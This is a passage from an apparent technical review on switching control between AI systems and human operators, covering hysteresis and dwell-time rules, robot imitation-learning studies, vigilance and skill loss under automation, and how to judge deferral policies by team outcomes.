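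A minimum dwell time prevents another switch for a fixed period after each one. A dwell time of 10 seconds limits control to about six switches a minute, regardless of noise. It has no effect if the last switch was long ago, but it is dangerous when the model fails just after taking control back. Suppose the autopilot takes over again one second before its score collapses at 255 feet. The system can't request a takeover for nine more seconds, and by then the aircraft is at 200 feet. With the previous section's figures, the expected loss of handing over rises from 0.10 to 0.212. To avoid this, the designer can apply the dwell time only to hand-backs to the autopilot, so that the pilot keeps control for at least 10 seconds but the system can request a takeover at any moment.

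Filtering smooths the score before the system compares it with a threshold. A common filter is

E_t = α · e_t + (1 − α) · E_(t−1),

where e_t is the latest sample and E_t the smoothed score. With α = 0.06, the filter reduces independent noise to 18% of its original standard deviation. After a sudden drop, at ten samples a second, the smoothed score covers half the distance in 1.1 seconds and 90% of it in 3.7 seconds.

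Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, tried this filter with the same α. Their software compared a robot's speed towards its goal with the speed that an ideal planner suggested. When the smoothed difference passed a single threshold, the software switched between remote control and autonomous driving. The researchers had tuned the filter and threshold on recordings of people's own switches, but in a small trial the software switched so often that they replaced it. The new version used fuzzy logic, which grades an error as small, medium or large. It did not switch while the robot was reversing, because whoever was in control might be getting the robot out of trouble.

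A cumulative-sum test adds up evidence over time. Let z be the number of standard deviations by which a sample falls below the score's normal level. After each sample, the system updates a total,

S ← max(0, S + z − 1),

and requests a takeover when S exceeds 5. While the score is normal, S keeps returning to zero, and with independent noise a false request comes about once in three hours. If the score drops by two standard deviations, S grows by about 1 per sample and the request comes after about 0.6 seconds. A drop of only one standard deviation takes about four seconds to detect, and smaller drops take much longer. Correlated noise makes false requests more frequent.

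The remaining remedy is an explicit penalty for switching. Suppose a designer sets the penalty at 0.03, in the same units as the chance of a failed landing. The system then switches, in either direction, only when doing so would lower the expected loss by more than 0.03. This creates two thresholds 0.06 apart, so the penalty is also a form of hysteresis, but the width of the gap depends on the harm a switch does and not on the noise. The system still switches late. If the autopilot's disadvantage grows by 0.01 a second, the system hands over three seconds after the pilot becomes the better choice.

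### Fewer and longer interventions

Two studies from 2021 tested hysteresis on robots that learn by copying a human supervisor, who takes control when the robot needs help. Both built on SafeDAgger, an earlier method that trains a classifier to predict when the robot's action would differ too much from the supervisor's. SafeDAgger uses the same threshold to request help and to return control to the robot.

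Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, added a stricter threshold for the hand-back. They also replaced the prediction with a measurement at that point, because once the supervisor is acting, software can compare the supervisor's action with the one the robot would have chosen. They defined the supervisor's burden as

B = L · C + D,

where C is the number of switches, L the time each switch takes, and D the number of actions the supervisor performs. A supervisor who takes control ten times for two actions each has a burden of 20L + 20. One who takes control twice for ten actions each has a burden of 4L + 20.

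On three simulated walking robots, with an algorithm as the supervisor, LazyDAgger caused 79%, 56% and 46% fewer switches than SafeDAgger. A person supervised the test on a real robot, which had to smooth, align and fold a piece of fabric. Over ten attempts, LazyDAgger caused 21 switches and SafeDAgger 53, and the robot succeeded eight times with LazyDAgger and twice with SafeDAgger. The person performed more actions with LazyDAgger, 43 against 34, but in longer stretches of about four actions instead of one or two. SafeDAgger often returned control to the robot before it was past the difficult part.

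Hoque and colleagues assume that the task can pause while control switches. The fabric stays in place while the supervisor gets ready, so a slow switch wastes time but does no damage. An aircraft on approach cannot pause, so the time per switch, L, affects safety as well as workload.

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) has a robot request help when either novelty or risk is high. Novelty is a kind of out-of-distribution score that measures how much several copies of the robot's policy disagree. Risk is one minus the estimated chance that the robot will complete the task. A familiar situation, such as placing a ring over a peg, can still be risky. The robot takes back control only if its proposed action is close to the supervisor's and its risk is below a stricter threshold than the one for requesting help. The designer chooses how often the robot should request help.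 If the target is 1% of steps, the software sets the request thresholds at the values that 1% of past steps exceeded.

Ten people then supervised three simulated robots at once while playing a card-matching game between interventions. The table gives averages per session.

| Method | Interventions | Robot tasks completed | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
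| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

This evidence is stronger than in most work on deferral, because real people received the handovers live and had another task to do. It also suggests that frequent switching harms the person's other work. But reducing the number of switches is not enough. In a separate test with one robot and a supervisor available, LazyDAgger intervened less than half as often as SafeDAgger, but the robot succeeded in 11 of 20 attempts, compared with 17 for SafeDAgger. ThriftyDAgger intervened least of the three and succeeded in all 20.

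### When a switch is worth its cost

Later work derives the switching thresholds from costs. Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Flip-Team*, treat a human and an autonomous controller as a team that minimises one shared cost. The state consists of the physical situation, such as height and vertical speed, and who has control. At each step, the human and the controller each either act or do nothing:

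- If the human has control, it passes to the controller only if both act.
- If the controller has control and both act, it passes to the human.
- If the controller has control and only the human acts, it passes to the human with probability p.
- In all other cases, control stays where it is.

The total cost includes the cost of flying or driving under whoever has control, plus h each time the human acts and a each time the controller acts. The cost h stands for the effort of switching attention. The method works backwards from the last step and calculates

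D = expected future cost with the controller in charge next − expected future cost with the human in charge next.

A positive D means that the human would do better. If the human has control, the team should hand it back when D ≤ −(h + a). If the controller has control, the team has three options, with these costs compared with leaving things as they are:

| Option | Extra cost |
|---|---|
| Controller keeps control | 0 |
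| Human overrides alone | h − p · D |
| Both agree to hand over | h + a − D |

The team should choose the option with the lowest loss. When p is at least h/(h + a), the controller should keep control while D is below h/p, the human should override when D is between h/p and a/(1 − p), and both should agree to a handover when D is above a/(1 − p). When p is below h/(h + a), overriding alone never has the lowest loss, so the controller should keep control until D exceeds h + a, at which point both should agree to a handover.

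With h = 0.3, a = 0.2 and p = 0.7, the human should override once D reaches 0.43, and the team should hand control back only when D falls to −0.5. Between those values, whoever has control keeps it. This hysteresis follows from the costs, so a designer doesn't have to set its width.

The published rule differs from this when p is low, because the proof omits the comparison between an agreed handover and leaving the controller in charge. With p = 0.3, the published rule triggers a handover as soon as D exceeds 0.29. At D = 0.4, that handover would lose 0.5 and gain only 0.4.

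The meaning of p also changes between this work and its companion, Banik and Hovakimyan's *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026). In *Flip-Team*, p is the chance that an attempt to override succeeds. In the companion paper, it is the human's tendency to override at all, which a system could estimate from how often the person has overridden before. The companion paper recommends alerting the person when this estimate is below h/(h + a). But the formula counts the full h even when no override happens, which makes sense for a failed attempt but not for a person who never tried. If h counted only when an override happened, overriding would be better than doing nothing whenever D is at least h, regardless of p.

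Banik and Hovakimyan tested the rule on a simulated drone that had to descend to a set height. Two feedback controllers stood in for the human and the machine.

| Policy | Total cost | Switches |
|---|---|---|
| Flip-Team | 40.5 | 1.8 |
| Always human | 43.2 | 0 |
| Always autonomous | 45.6 | 0 |
| Single threshold on tracking error | 55.3 | 0.92 |

Flip-Team's total cost was therefore 6% lower than the simulated human's alone and 11% lower than the machine's alone. (The paper's conclusion gives 35% and 47%, which do not match its results.) It switched about twice as often as the single threshold, so its advantage came from better timing, not fewer switches. The comparison doesn't include a rule with two thresholds. In the reported policy, the human also overrides early in the task, when p is 0.3, although with these costs an override should never be the lowest-cost option when p is below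 0.6.

In a simulated lane-keeping task, Banik and Hovakimyan report a worst-case cost of 219.8 for Flip-Team, 222.5 for the human alone and 270.2 for the machine alone. Flip-Team's cost is about 1% lower than the human's.

Both tasks lasted three seconds, and control switched within a tenth of a second. Three seconds is barely longer than drivers' average takeover time, so a real person could hardly have taken control and handed it back. The cost h covers the effort of a switch but not its duration, and the model includes no time budget. Banik and Hovakimyan leave tests with real people to future work.

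### Hysteresis between two machines

*Calibrating World Action Models* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses hysteresis to switch between two AI controllers for a robot arm. A fast controller estimates its own chance of completing the task before each short sequence of movements. When the estimate falls below a threshold, a slower agent based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra takes over. The fast controller resumes when the estimate rises above a second threshold, 0.05 higher. On three physical tasks, one of the fast controllers succeeded 44% of the time alone and 82% with the agent handling 30% of the sequences. These results are for the whole system and don't isolate the effect of the hysteresis.

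A gap of 0.05 would probably be too narrow for a person. If the estimate stayed midway between the thresholds and its noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, control would switch about every three decisions. The agent can handle this because it examines the scene afresh each time, has no other task to interrupt, and doesn't get tired or startled. The objects on the table also mostly stay still while it works. A person has none of these advantages, so each needless switch is much more disruptive.

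### Who may hand control back

In the DAgger methods, software alone determines when the robot takes back control. This is reasonable for folding fabric, but an autopilot that re-engaged by itself could interrupt a pilot mid-correction or leave the pilot unsure who was flying. Even the two copilots of Air France 447 briefly took control from each other.

Control can also switch more often when both the human and the software can switch it at any time. In a second experiment by Chiou and colleagues, 12 people drove a real robot through offices and a corridor to find mock disaster victims. Control switched 9.1 times per run when only the person could switch it, and 15.1 times when the fuzzy-logic software could too. The software made 3.4 of those switches, so people also switched more often than they did without it, perhaps to reverse its choices. Chiou and colleagues believe the two were in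 conflict over control. Runs with more switches by the software also took longer, but this may be because the software acted when the robot was already doing badly.

Their earlier experiment, with a simulated robot, suggests that people also switch more than they need to. The same 16 people switched 10.4 times per run when only they could switch, compared with 3.1 switches per run when only the software could. Runs were slightly faster when the software controlled switching, at 392 seconds against 419, but the participants had more practice by then.

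For an aircraft, a sensible arrangement lets the pilot take control at any time, with no dwell time or threshold, and lets the autopilot take it back only after it offers to and the pilot accepts. This prevents rapid switching unless the pilot keeps accepting. However, a pilot who becomes incapacitated after taking over can't accept, so the design needs a separate rule for a pilot who stops responding.

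### Matching control inputs at the switch

A single switch can disturb an aircraft's flight if the new controller's first input differs from the old controller's last. Suppose the autopilot is holding the elevator, which controls pitch, 4 degrees up to keep the nose level. If the pilot takes over with the control column centred, the elevator returns to zero and the nose drops. Rapid switching would repeat this jolt at every switch.

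Engineers can prevent it by having the autopilot move the pilot's column as it flies, so that the column is already in the right position when the pilot takes hold. Another method fades from one input to the other:

elevator = (1 − s) · autopilot's input + s · pilot's input,

with s rising from 0 to 1 over, say, two seconds. In the example, the elevator would be at 2 degrees after one second instead of dropping to zero at once. But a pilot who has to pull up sharply doesn't have full control until the fade ends, so an urgent takeover needs a way to skip it.

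Engineers can design an autopilot to set its internal values when it regains control so that its first command equals the pilot's last. Otherwise, if the autopilot adds up past errors to correct a persistent one, as many controllers do, and keeps doing so while the pilot is flying, it may start with a large, unnecessary correction.

LazyDAgger's hand-back test has a similar benefit, since the robot takes control back only when its proposed action is close to the supervisor's. A system can't run that test before handing control to a person, because it has no human action to compare with its own until the person takes over.

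## What do rare handovers do to vigilance and manual skill?

When handovers are rare, a person can become worse at taking over because they may watch less closely, lose track of the situation, and forget how to do the task. The timing and switching rules in the previous two sections treat the person's ability as given, but Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation changes that ability.

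Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aviation. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the operator with the rest, usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Better automation makes takeovers rarer, so the operator gets less practice and is probably less skilled than average. The remaining takeovers are also harder and require more skill than average, because something unusual has normally gone wrong. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training operators.

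Learning to defer can make this problem worse, because the rejector hands over the cases that the model handles badly. Suppose a model improves from deciding 90 of every 100 cases to deciding 99. The person then gets a tenth as much practice, and the one remaining case is too hard even for the better model.

### Watching for rare events

Norman Mackworth was commissioned in 1943 to study why British radar operators were missing German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. His experiments showed that people detect fewer brief signals after about half an hour on watch, a decline now known as the vigilance decrement. A review, *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), reports that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance helped Mackworth's participants, but urging them to pay attention did not. In a later experiment, 30-second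 interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced the decline.

Researchers disagree about why people detect fewer signals. Signal detection theory separates two causes. Sensitivity, d′, is how well a person can tell a signal from everything else, and the criterion, c, is how much evidence they require before reporting one. With Φ for the standard normal distribution function,

share of signals detected = Φ(d′/2 − c)

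share of non-signals reported = Φ(−d′/2 − c).

A third possible cause is that the person stops looking part of the time. In this invented example, each cause lowers detection from 84% to 50% but changes false alarms by a different amount.

| | Signals detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch (d′ = 2, c = 0) | 84% | 16% |
| Stricter criterion (d′ = 2, c = 1) | 50% | 2% |
| Lower sensitivity (d′ = 1, c = 0.5) | 50% | 16% |
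| Looking away 40% of the time | 50% | 10% |

The remedy depends on the cause. Someone who has become too reluctant to report a signal may need a different expectation of how common signals are, while someone who is looking away needs to be interrupted.

Experiments have had conflicting results on whether sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from non-targets, falls over time. In one, people searched a row of six disks every two seconds for a slightly larger disk. Detections and false alarms both tended to fall over time, but sensitivity did not. Other experiments did find a fall in sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate point out that a person who stops attending for a while could appear to have both a stricter criterion for reporting a target and lower sensitivity.

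People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even without a long watch, which is known as the low-prevalence effect. In an artificial baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites other experiments in which lower prevalence raised the miss rate from 10% to between 30% and 40%. These misses differ from failures to catch a brief signal, because a screening image stays visible until the searcher moves on (*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*). Radiologists and airport security officers are also susceptible to the effect.

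The usual explanation for why people miss rare targets more often is that they require more evidence to report one and give up the search sooner. Feedback can strengthen the effect by repeatedly confirming that nothing was there. In a test with road hazards, the effect appeared only when people received feedback. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026), Dewis, Hout and colleagues instead attribute most of the misses to wandering attention, based on a study of 60 people searching for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials.

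An audible handover request alerts the pilot to the failure, so vigilance matters most when the rejector misses an error. Together, the three runway monitors described earlier missed 52% of the network's errors. A better monitor would miss fewer errors, but the pilot would then have less reason to expect one without an alarm and would probably be worse at noticing it.

In a queue of cases, deferral can instead make the target more common among the cases a person reads. In North American breast screening, there are three or four cancers for every 1,000 women. If a model cleared 900 of 1,000 films without missing any of four cancers, the 100 films left for the radiologist would contain all four, which is ten times the original prevalence. But a radiologist who checked the 900 cleared films for mistakes would be looking for cancers that almost never appear.

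### Losing track of the situation

A person who has not been controlling a system may struggle to take it over, even with full skill and a clear alarm. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied it in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* by automating a navigation task with an expert system, software that makes decisions from stored rules, and then making the software fail. People who were less aware of the situation took longer to make decisions after the failure. How much control people had while the software was working strongly affected how much awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris thought this was most likely because people process information less actively when they only monitor.

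Such a person lacks the knowledge that Bainbridge described in operators who control a plant by hand. These operators keep in mind the results of their own predictions and decisions about the plant, not the raw readings, and this knowledge takes time to build up. Some came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to acquire it. The pilot in the landing example has at most 65 seconds to do so.

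In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) measured how often pilots' attention drifts. Sixteen airline pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator, and about every two minutes an experimenter asked what kind of thing they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, 20% of their thoughts had nothing to do with the flight. The figure was 11.7% when they flew by hand with a flight director, which displays the control inputs to make, and 6.9% without one.

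A pilot can lose track of the situation within a single flight, and good training beforehand doesn't prevent it. Given enough time and information, the pilot can recover without any new training.

### Hand-flying and cognitive skills

Casner and colleagues also tested whether automation had eroded the pilots' skills. The pilots averaged 17,844 flight hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft, and only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. Even so, their hand-flying was mostly sound. On the arrival, without either aid, they strayed from 1 of 48 assigned courses and missed 7 of 48 assigned speeds. With the autopilot, they strayed from no courses and missed 4 speeds.

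The pilots did worse at keeping track of the flight. When they had to navigate without the computer that normally follows the route, only one of the 16 completed the arrival, approach and climb-away without a significant error. Four failed to set the final course printed on their chart, and three descended below the published minimum height. All 16 had learned this kind of navigation, but none still practised it.

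The researchers then introduced instrument faults and secretly disabled the warnings that normally identify them. When every airspeed display was wrong, as at the start of the Air France 447 emergency, 15 pilots followed the false speed until the stall warning went off. Fourteen lowered the nose at the first warning, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots triggered the warning at least four times.

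These results show weak performance but not whether it had declined, because the researchers tested each pilot on only one occasion and had no comparison group. Casner and colleagues summarise a 1971 experiment that did measure decline. After four months without flying, newly trained pilots had kept most of their hand-eye skills, but their memory for procedures and ability to keep track of the flight had deteriorated significantly.

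Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (r = 0.56), but with only 16 pilots, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. The correlation may mean that pilots who follow what the automation is doing keep their skills, or that some pilots are both less attentive and less skilled.

Hand-flying skills might also hold up less well in future. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings apply to pilots who first mastered hand-flying. Bainbridge had raised the same concern about plants, where former manual operators supervised the first automated systems using skills their successors would never have the chance to learn.

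### Colonoscopy without the AI

A study of doctors suggests that their performance without automation might fall within months of its introduction. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) followed 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. The centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen during examinations, then switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

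The endoscopists had found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). Afterwards they found one in 22.4% (145 of 648). The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

There are several objections to blaming the software:

- **Workload:** the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI, after Poland suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. In a comment to Science Media Centre UK, which also appears in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that a busier schedule could explain the fall.
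- **Speed:** Osmani also questions whether doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. They may have changed their habits instead.
- **Chance:** detection fell most at the centres where it had been highest. Some of those high rates may have been luck, and would then have fallen anyway.
- **Results with the AI:** after its introduction, the endoscopists found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations that used it. If they had lost only their unaided ability, the software should have brought detection back to at least 28.4%. Something that affected both kinds of examination, such as workload, may be responsible, although less careful looking could also have affected both.

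The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, at 0.062 before and 0.063 after. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter to the same journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may move their attention to other parts of the examination, which is harmful only if nobody preserves the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. The Polish researchers replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses.

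A longer study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* by Kudo, Ide and colleagues, found no decline. It analysed 4,712 matched patients over three years at one Japanese centre, where half of the examination rooms had the software. Detection without the software held steady, and the better endoscopists continued to improve. A later letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that endoscopists in the same study found large adenomas and invasive cancers more often without the AI. It attributes this to the software distracting them with trivial growths, which is a problem with using the AI rather than a loss of skill. Together, the studies suggest that a rapid loss of skill is possible but don't establish it.

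### The feedback loop

A trained deferral rule can reduce the accuracy of the person it relies on. Suppose a model is right on 98% of 90 routine cases and 70% of 10 difficult ones. When engineers collected the training data, the person decided every case and was right 95% of the time on both kinds. The rule therefore defers only the 10 difficult cases.

Deciding only those 10 cases for two years cut the person's accuracy to 65%. The model would now do better on them, at 70%, but the rejector still uses the person's old accuracy of 95%, so it continues to defer.

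Retraining on recent decisions corrects the estimate, but the new rule never defers, so the person loses their remaining practice. In the alternative in the last row of this table, the person also decides 20 routine cases, which is enough to keep them at 95%.

| Policy | Right answers per 100 cases |
|---|---|
| Deferral, as predicted from the training data | 97.7 |
| The same rule after the person's accuracy falls | 94.7 |
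| Retrained rule, which never defers | 95.2 |
| Deferral plus 20 routine cases for practice | 97.1 |

A rule that compares the model and the human one case at a time can't produce the last policy. The model is three points more accurate on each routine case, so the rule counts giving one to the person as a loss and misses the benefit, which comes later on the difficult cases.

Rare handovers also make the decline slow to detect. Suppose a designer suspects a problem if the person makes at least three mistakes in ten handovers. A person who is right 95% of the time would make that many mistakes in about 1% of such sets of ten, compared with about 74% for a person who is right 65% of the time. But a pilot who takes over twice a year would take five years to produce ten results. The methods described earlier that track recent answers would face the same shortage of data.

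### Practice, test cases and a minimum share

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time each shift. Casner and colleagues recommend some flying without the flight director, because following its instructions probably doesn't keep pilots' instrument-reading skills sharp. They also recommend more frequent practice at navigating and diagnosing faults. For hospitals, van de Sande and colleagues propose scheduling work with the AI off and separately auditing performance with and without it.

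None of these studies compared practice schedules. The Polish endoscopists still did 47% of their colonoscopies without AI, so if their decline was a real loss of skill, working unaided almost half the time didn't prevent it. The Japanese results are consistent with practice preserving skill, but there was no group that always used the AI.

Practising without the automation also gives worse results if the automation is better than the person. In the Polish data, doctors found an adenoma in about three fewer patients per 100 with the AI off, though that difference could be due to chance. A pilot can practise hand-flying in clear weather with little risk, but this gives little practice in diagnosing a fault.

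Inserted test cases address vigilance more directly. Airport scanners can add pictures of weapons to the X-rays of real bags, so that screeners see targets more often and learn whether they missed one. The evidence for this kind of remedy is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that one group of researchers tried seven ways to help people find rare targets. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms. Caruso and colleagues report that the benefit lasted into later periods when targets were rare again. However, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

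The false alarms can outweigh the benefit. In the earlier signal detection example, suppose test cases relaxed a radiologist's criterion from 1 to 0. With four cancers among 1,000 women, the radiologist would find between one and two more cancers and raise about 135 more false alarms. The extra detections may be worth the false alarms if a second look is cheap and safe.

A false takeover request close to the ground would be dangerous, and so would a staged failure during a real landing. Bainbridge also warned against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. A designer could insert harmless test messages during cruise, but these would test whether pilots notice a message, not whether they can land the plane.

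Giving the person a minimum share of cases keeps them in regular practice without staged failures. FALCON's lower limit on workload is one way to do this, although its simulated people don't lose skill from lack of practice. In the feedback-loop example, handing over the 20 routine cases loses 0.6 right answers per 100 but preserves 2.5 on the difficult cases, compared with never deferring. The gain would still exceed the loss if the person needed as many as 83 routine cases.

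Giving people a minimum share of cases, if these are all routine, will prepare them for difficult ones only if the skill carries over. Casner and colleagues' results make that doubtful for pilots, who could still fly by hand but had trouble diagnosing faults. The minimum share should therefore include some difficult cases, even some that the model could probably handle.

For continuous control, a minimum share means periods of manual flying or driving. *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, a thesis, examines alternating control this way between human and computer. Another option is to divide the task instead of the time, for example by letting the computer propose actions and the person choose one. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explores such intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep operators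 involved. Both options should help with awareness as well as skill, since the person has to follow the situation to act. But alternating control adds handovers, each with the risks described in the previous section.

### Whether simulator training is enough

There is a strong case for relying on simulators to maintain manual skill. Hand-eye skills last for months once a pilot has learned them well, so occasional sessions may be enough. Simulators also let pilots practice handling engine failures and false airspeed readings that they might never meet in service, without endangering anyone or giving up the automation's better performance on real flights. Casner and colleagues cite good evidence that even computer-based simulators can maintain cognitive skills such as navigation.

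Simulators seem less useful for preparing pilots for unfamiliar faults. Seven of the pilots in Casner and colleagues' study said they at least sometimes practised with puzzling instruments in their airline training, but they did no better than the others on the three faults. The researchers suggest that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures. More varied training might help, but Bainbridge pointed out that unforeseen faults can't be simulated. She recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies instead of fixed responses.

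Simulator training could replace much of the manual practice, but it can't keep a pilot attentive on a later flight or give them the knowledge of height, speed and recent events that they need to take over. The system would therefore still have to keep the pilot involved during the flight or give them time to catch up before handing over.

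## How should a deferral policy be judged by what the team achieves?

Engineers should judge a deferral policy by the results the model and the human produce together, including any errors after a handover. The risk–coverage curve plots the model's error rate only on the cases it decides itself, so it leaves out the human's errors. Two policies at the same point on the curve can therefore produce very different team results.

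### Two policies at the same point on the curve

Suppose that policies A and B both let the model decide 90% of cases, and that the model is wrong on 2% of those. On the cases the model passes over, the human is right 90% of the time under policy A and 60% under policy B. The team's error rate is

coverage · selective risk + (1 − coverage) · human's error rate on the deferred cases.

For policy A, this is 0.9 · 0.02 + 0.1 · 0.10 = 2.8%. For policy B, it is 0.9 · 0.02 + 0.1 · 0.40 = 5.8%, about twice as high.

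The policies might differ because they defer different cases. Policy A might hand over runway images with glare that a pilot can see past, while policy B hands over images with fog that neither the pilot nor the model can see through. They might also defer the same cases at different times, giving the pilot a minute to prepare under A and a few seconds under B.

A team error rate means little without a comparison. If the model would have been right on 70% of the cases it handed to the human, the model alone would be wrong 4.8% of the time (0.018 + 0.030 = 0.048). Policy A improves on that, but policy B makes more errors than never deferring.

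### How people respond to a deferral

Researchers usually take the human's error rate from old records. They assume that people decide a deferred case just as they would have without a model. Two experiments tested this assumption on people, and it did not hold in either.

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, studied deferral in the task of judging whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Their system deferred when the model's score fell within a middle range, which they had chosen using past human labels. They showed 198 people recruited online 80 deferred photographs each, 20 with each of four messages. They picked the photographs so that the model was right on exactly half.

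| People's accuracy | Not told of the deferral | Told of the deferral |
|---|---|---|
| Model's prediction hidden | 58.4% | 61.9% |
| Model's prediction shown | about 56% | about 59% |

The figures in the bottom row follow from the averages that Bondi and colleagues report. Simply telling people that the model had deferred raised their accuracy by 3.5 percentage points. The researchers suspect that people concentrated more because they expected a hard photograph, and recommend recording response times to test this.

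Showing people the model's prediction lowered their accuracy. On photographs that the model got wrong, people who saw only its prediction were right 41.9% of the time, compared with 50.6% with the other messages. Correct predictions raised accuracy by less than wrong ones lowered it, because people already tended to agree with the model when it was right.

The experiment also shows how misleading average accuracy can be. Volunteers who had labelled the wider collection were right on about 96% of photographs. The experiment used different people, but the gap between 96% and about 60% mostly reflects how hard the deferred photographs were.

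*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) reports a less welcome change in behaviour. The researchers gave 259 clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure, which can have up to three causes at once, each with its own treatment. Every clinician decided three cases without AI, then six with it. In the six AI cases, a randomly chosen half of the clinicians saw all of the model's predictions. The other half saw a message that the model deferred to them wherever its prediction was likely to mislead.

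The table covers only decisions where the AI's prediction was likely to mislead. A needless treatment is for a condition the patient didn't have, and a missed treatment is one the patient needed but didn't get.

| | Right decisions | Needless treatments | Missed treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Misleading prediction shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| AI deferred | 55% | 41% | 42% |

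Deferring removed the extra needless treatments but not the extra missed ones. The 7-point gap in right decisions between the first and last rows could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant. Clinicians may have taken a missing prediction for a condition as a sign that the patient didn't have it. They may also have given more thought to the conditions that still had a prediction on the screen.

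The experiment tested the effect of a deferral, not a learned rejector. Jabbour and colleagues used the known diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones. A real rejector would choose less well, so the team would probably do worse. However, the cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or boredom could explain part of the rise in missed treatments. In an exploratory analysis, missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by only 2 among those who had, which suggests training might help.

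The two results are compatible. Bondi and colleagues asked one question per photograph and compared people who knew the AI had deferred with people who didn't. Jabbour and colleagues withheld some of the AI's answers while showing others, and compared the result with having no AI. A cockpit display that removes the runway position but still shows height and speed is closer to the clinicians' screen than to the photograph task.

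### Whether people and AI do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured the performance of the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. It expressed each difference in performance as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 means an average 2.3 points lower.

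Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using 420 newer papers. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work.

| Human and AI together, compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| the human alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| the better of the human and the AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |

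Whether AI help appears to improve results depends on the comparison. People usually did better with AI help than without it, but on average the stronger of the two, human or model, would have done better alone. A deferral policy should also have to beat the stronger one, since always using the model and always using the human are both simpler than deferring.

In the 2024 analysis, people working with an AI did better than either alone (g = 0.46) when the human was better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54) when the AI was better. In one set of experiments it describes, people judged hotel reviews and pictures of birds with an AI that was right 73% of the time on each. People alone were right on 55% of the reviews, and with the AI they were right on 69%, still below the AI's 73%. On the birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues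 suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to ignore the AI.

These averages are weak evidence about deferral itself, because in more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave advice and a human made every final decision. Only three experiments divided the work in advance. They gave a g of 0.22, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so the effect could be anything from a moderate loss to a large gain. In the 2026 analysis, the experiments that divided the work had better results, but they may also have differed in other ways.

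Evidence from health care points the other way. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises Liu and colleagues' meta-analysis of 52 studies, in which clinicians who considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment did better than teams that used sequential hand-offs. A sequential hand-off doesn't necessarily defer to the person more likely to be right, so this finding is a reason for caution more than a refutation.

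Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, object that most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn when to trust the AI. Only 10 of the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis included conditions in which participants found out the right answers. The average g for teams, measured against the better of the human or the AI alone, was 0.12 with this feedback and −0.17 without it. When participants also saw explanations from the AI, the figures were 0.30 and −0.31. This evidence is tentative because no experiment randomly assigned feedback, but it supports letting people practise with a deferral policy before measuring what the team achieves.

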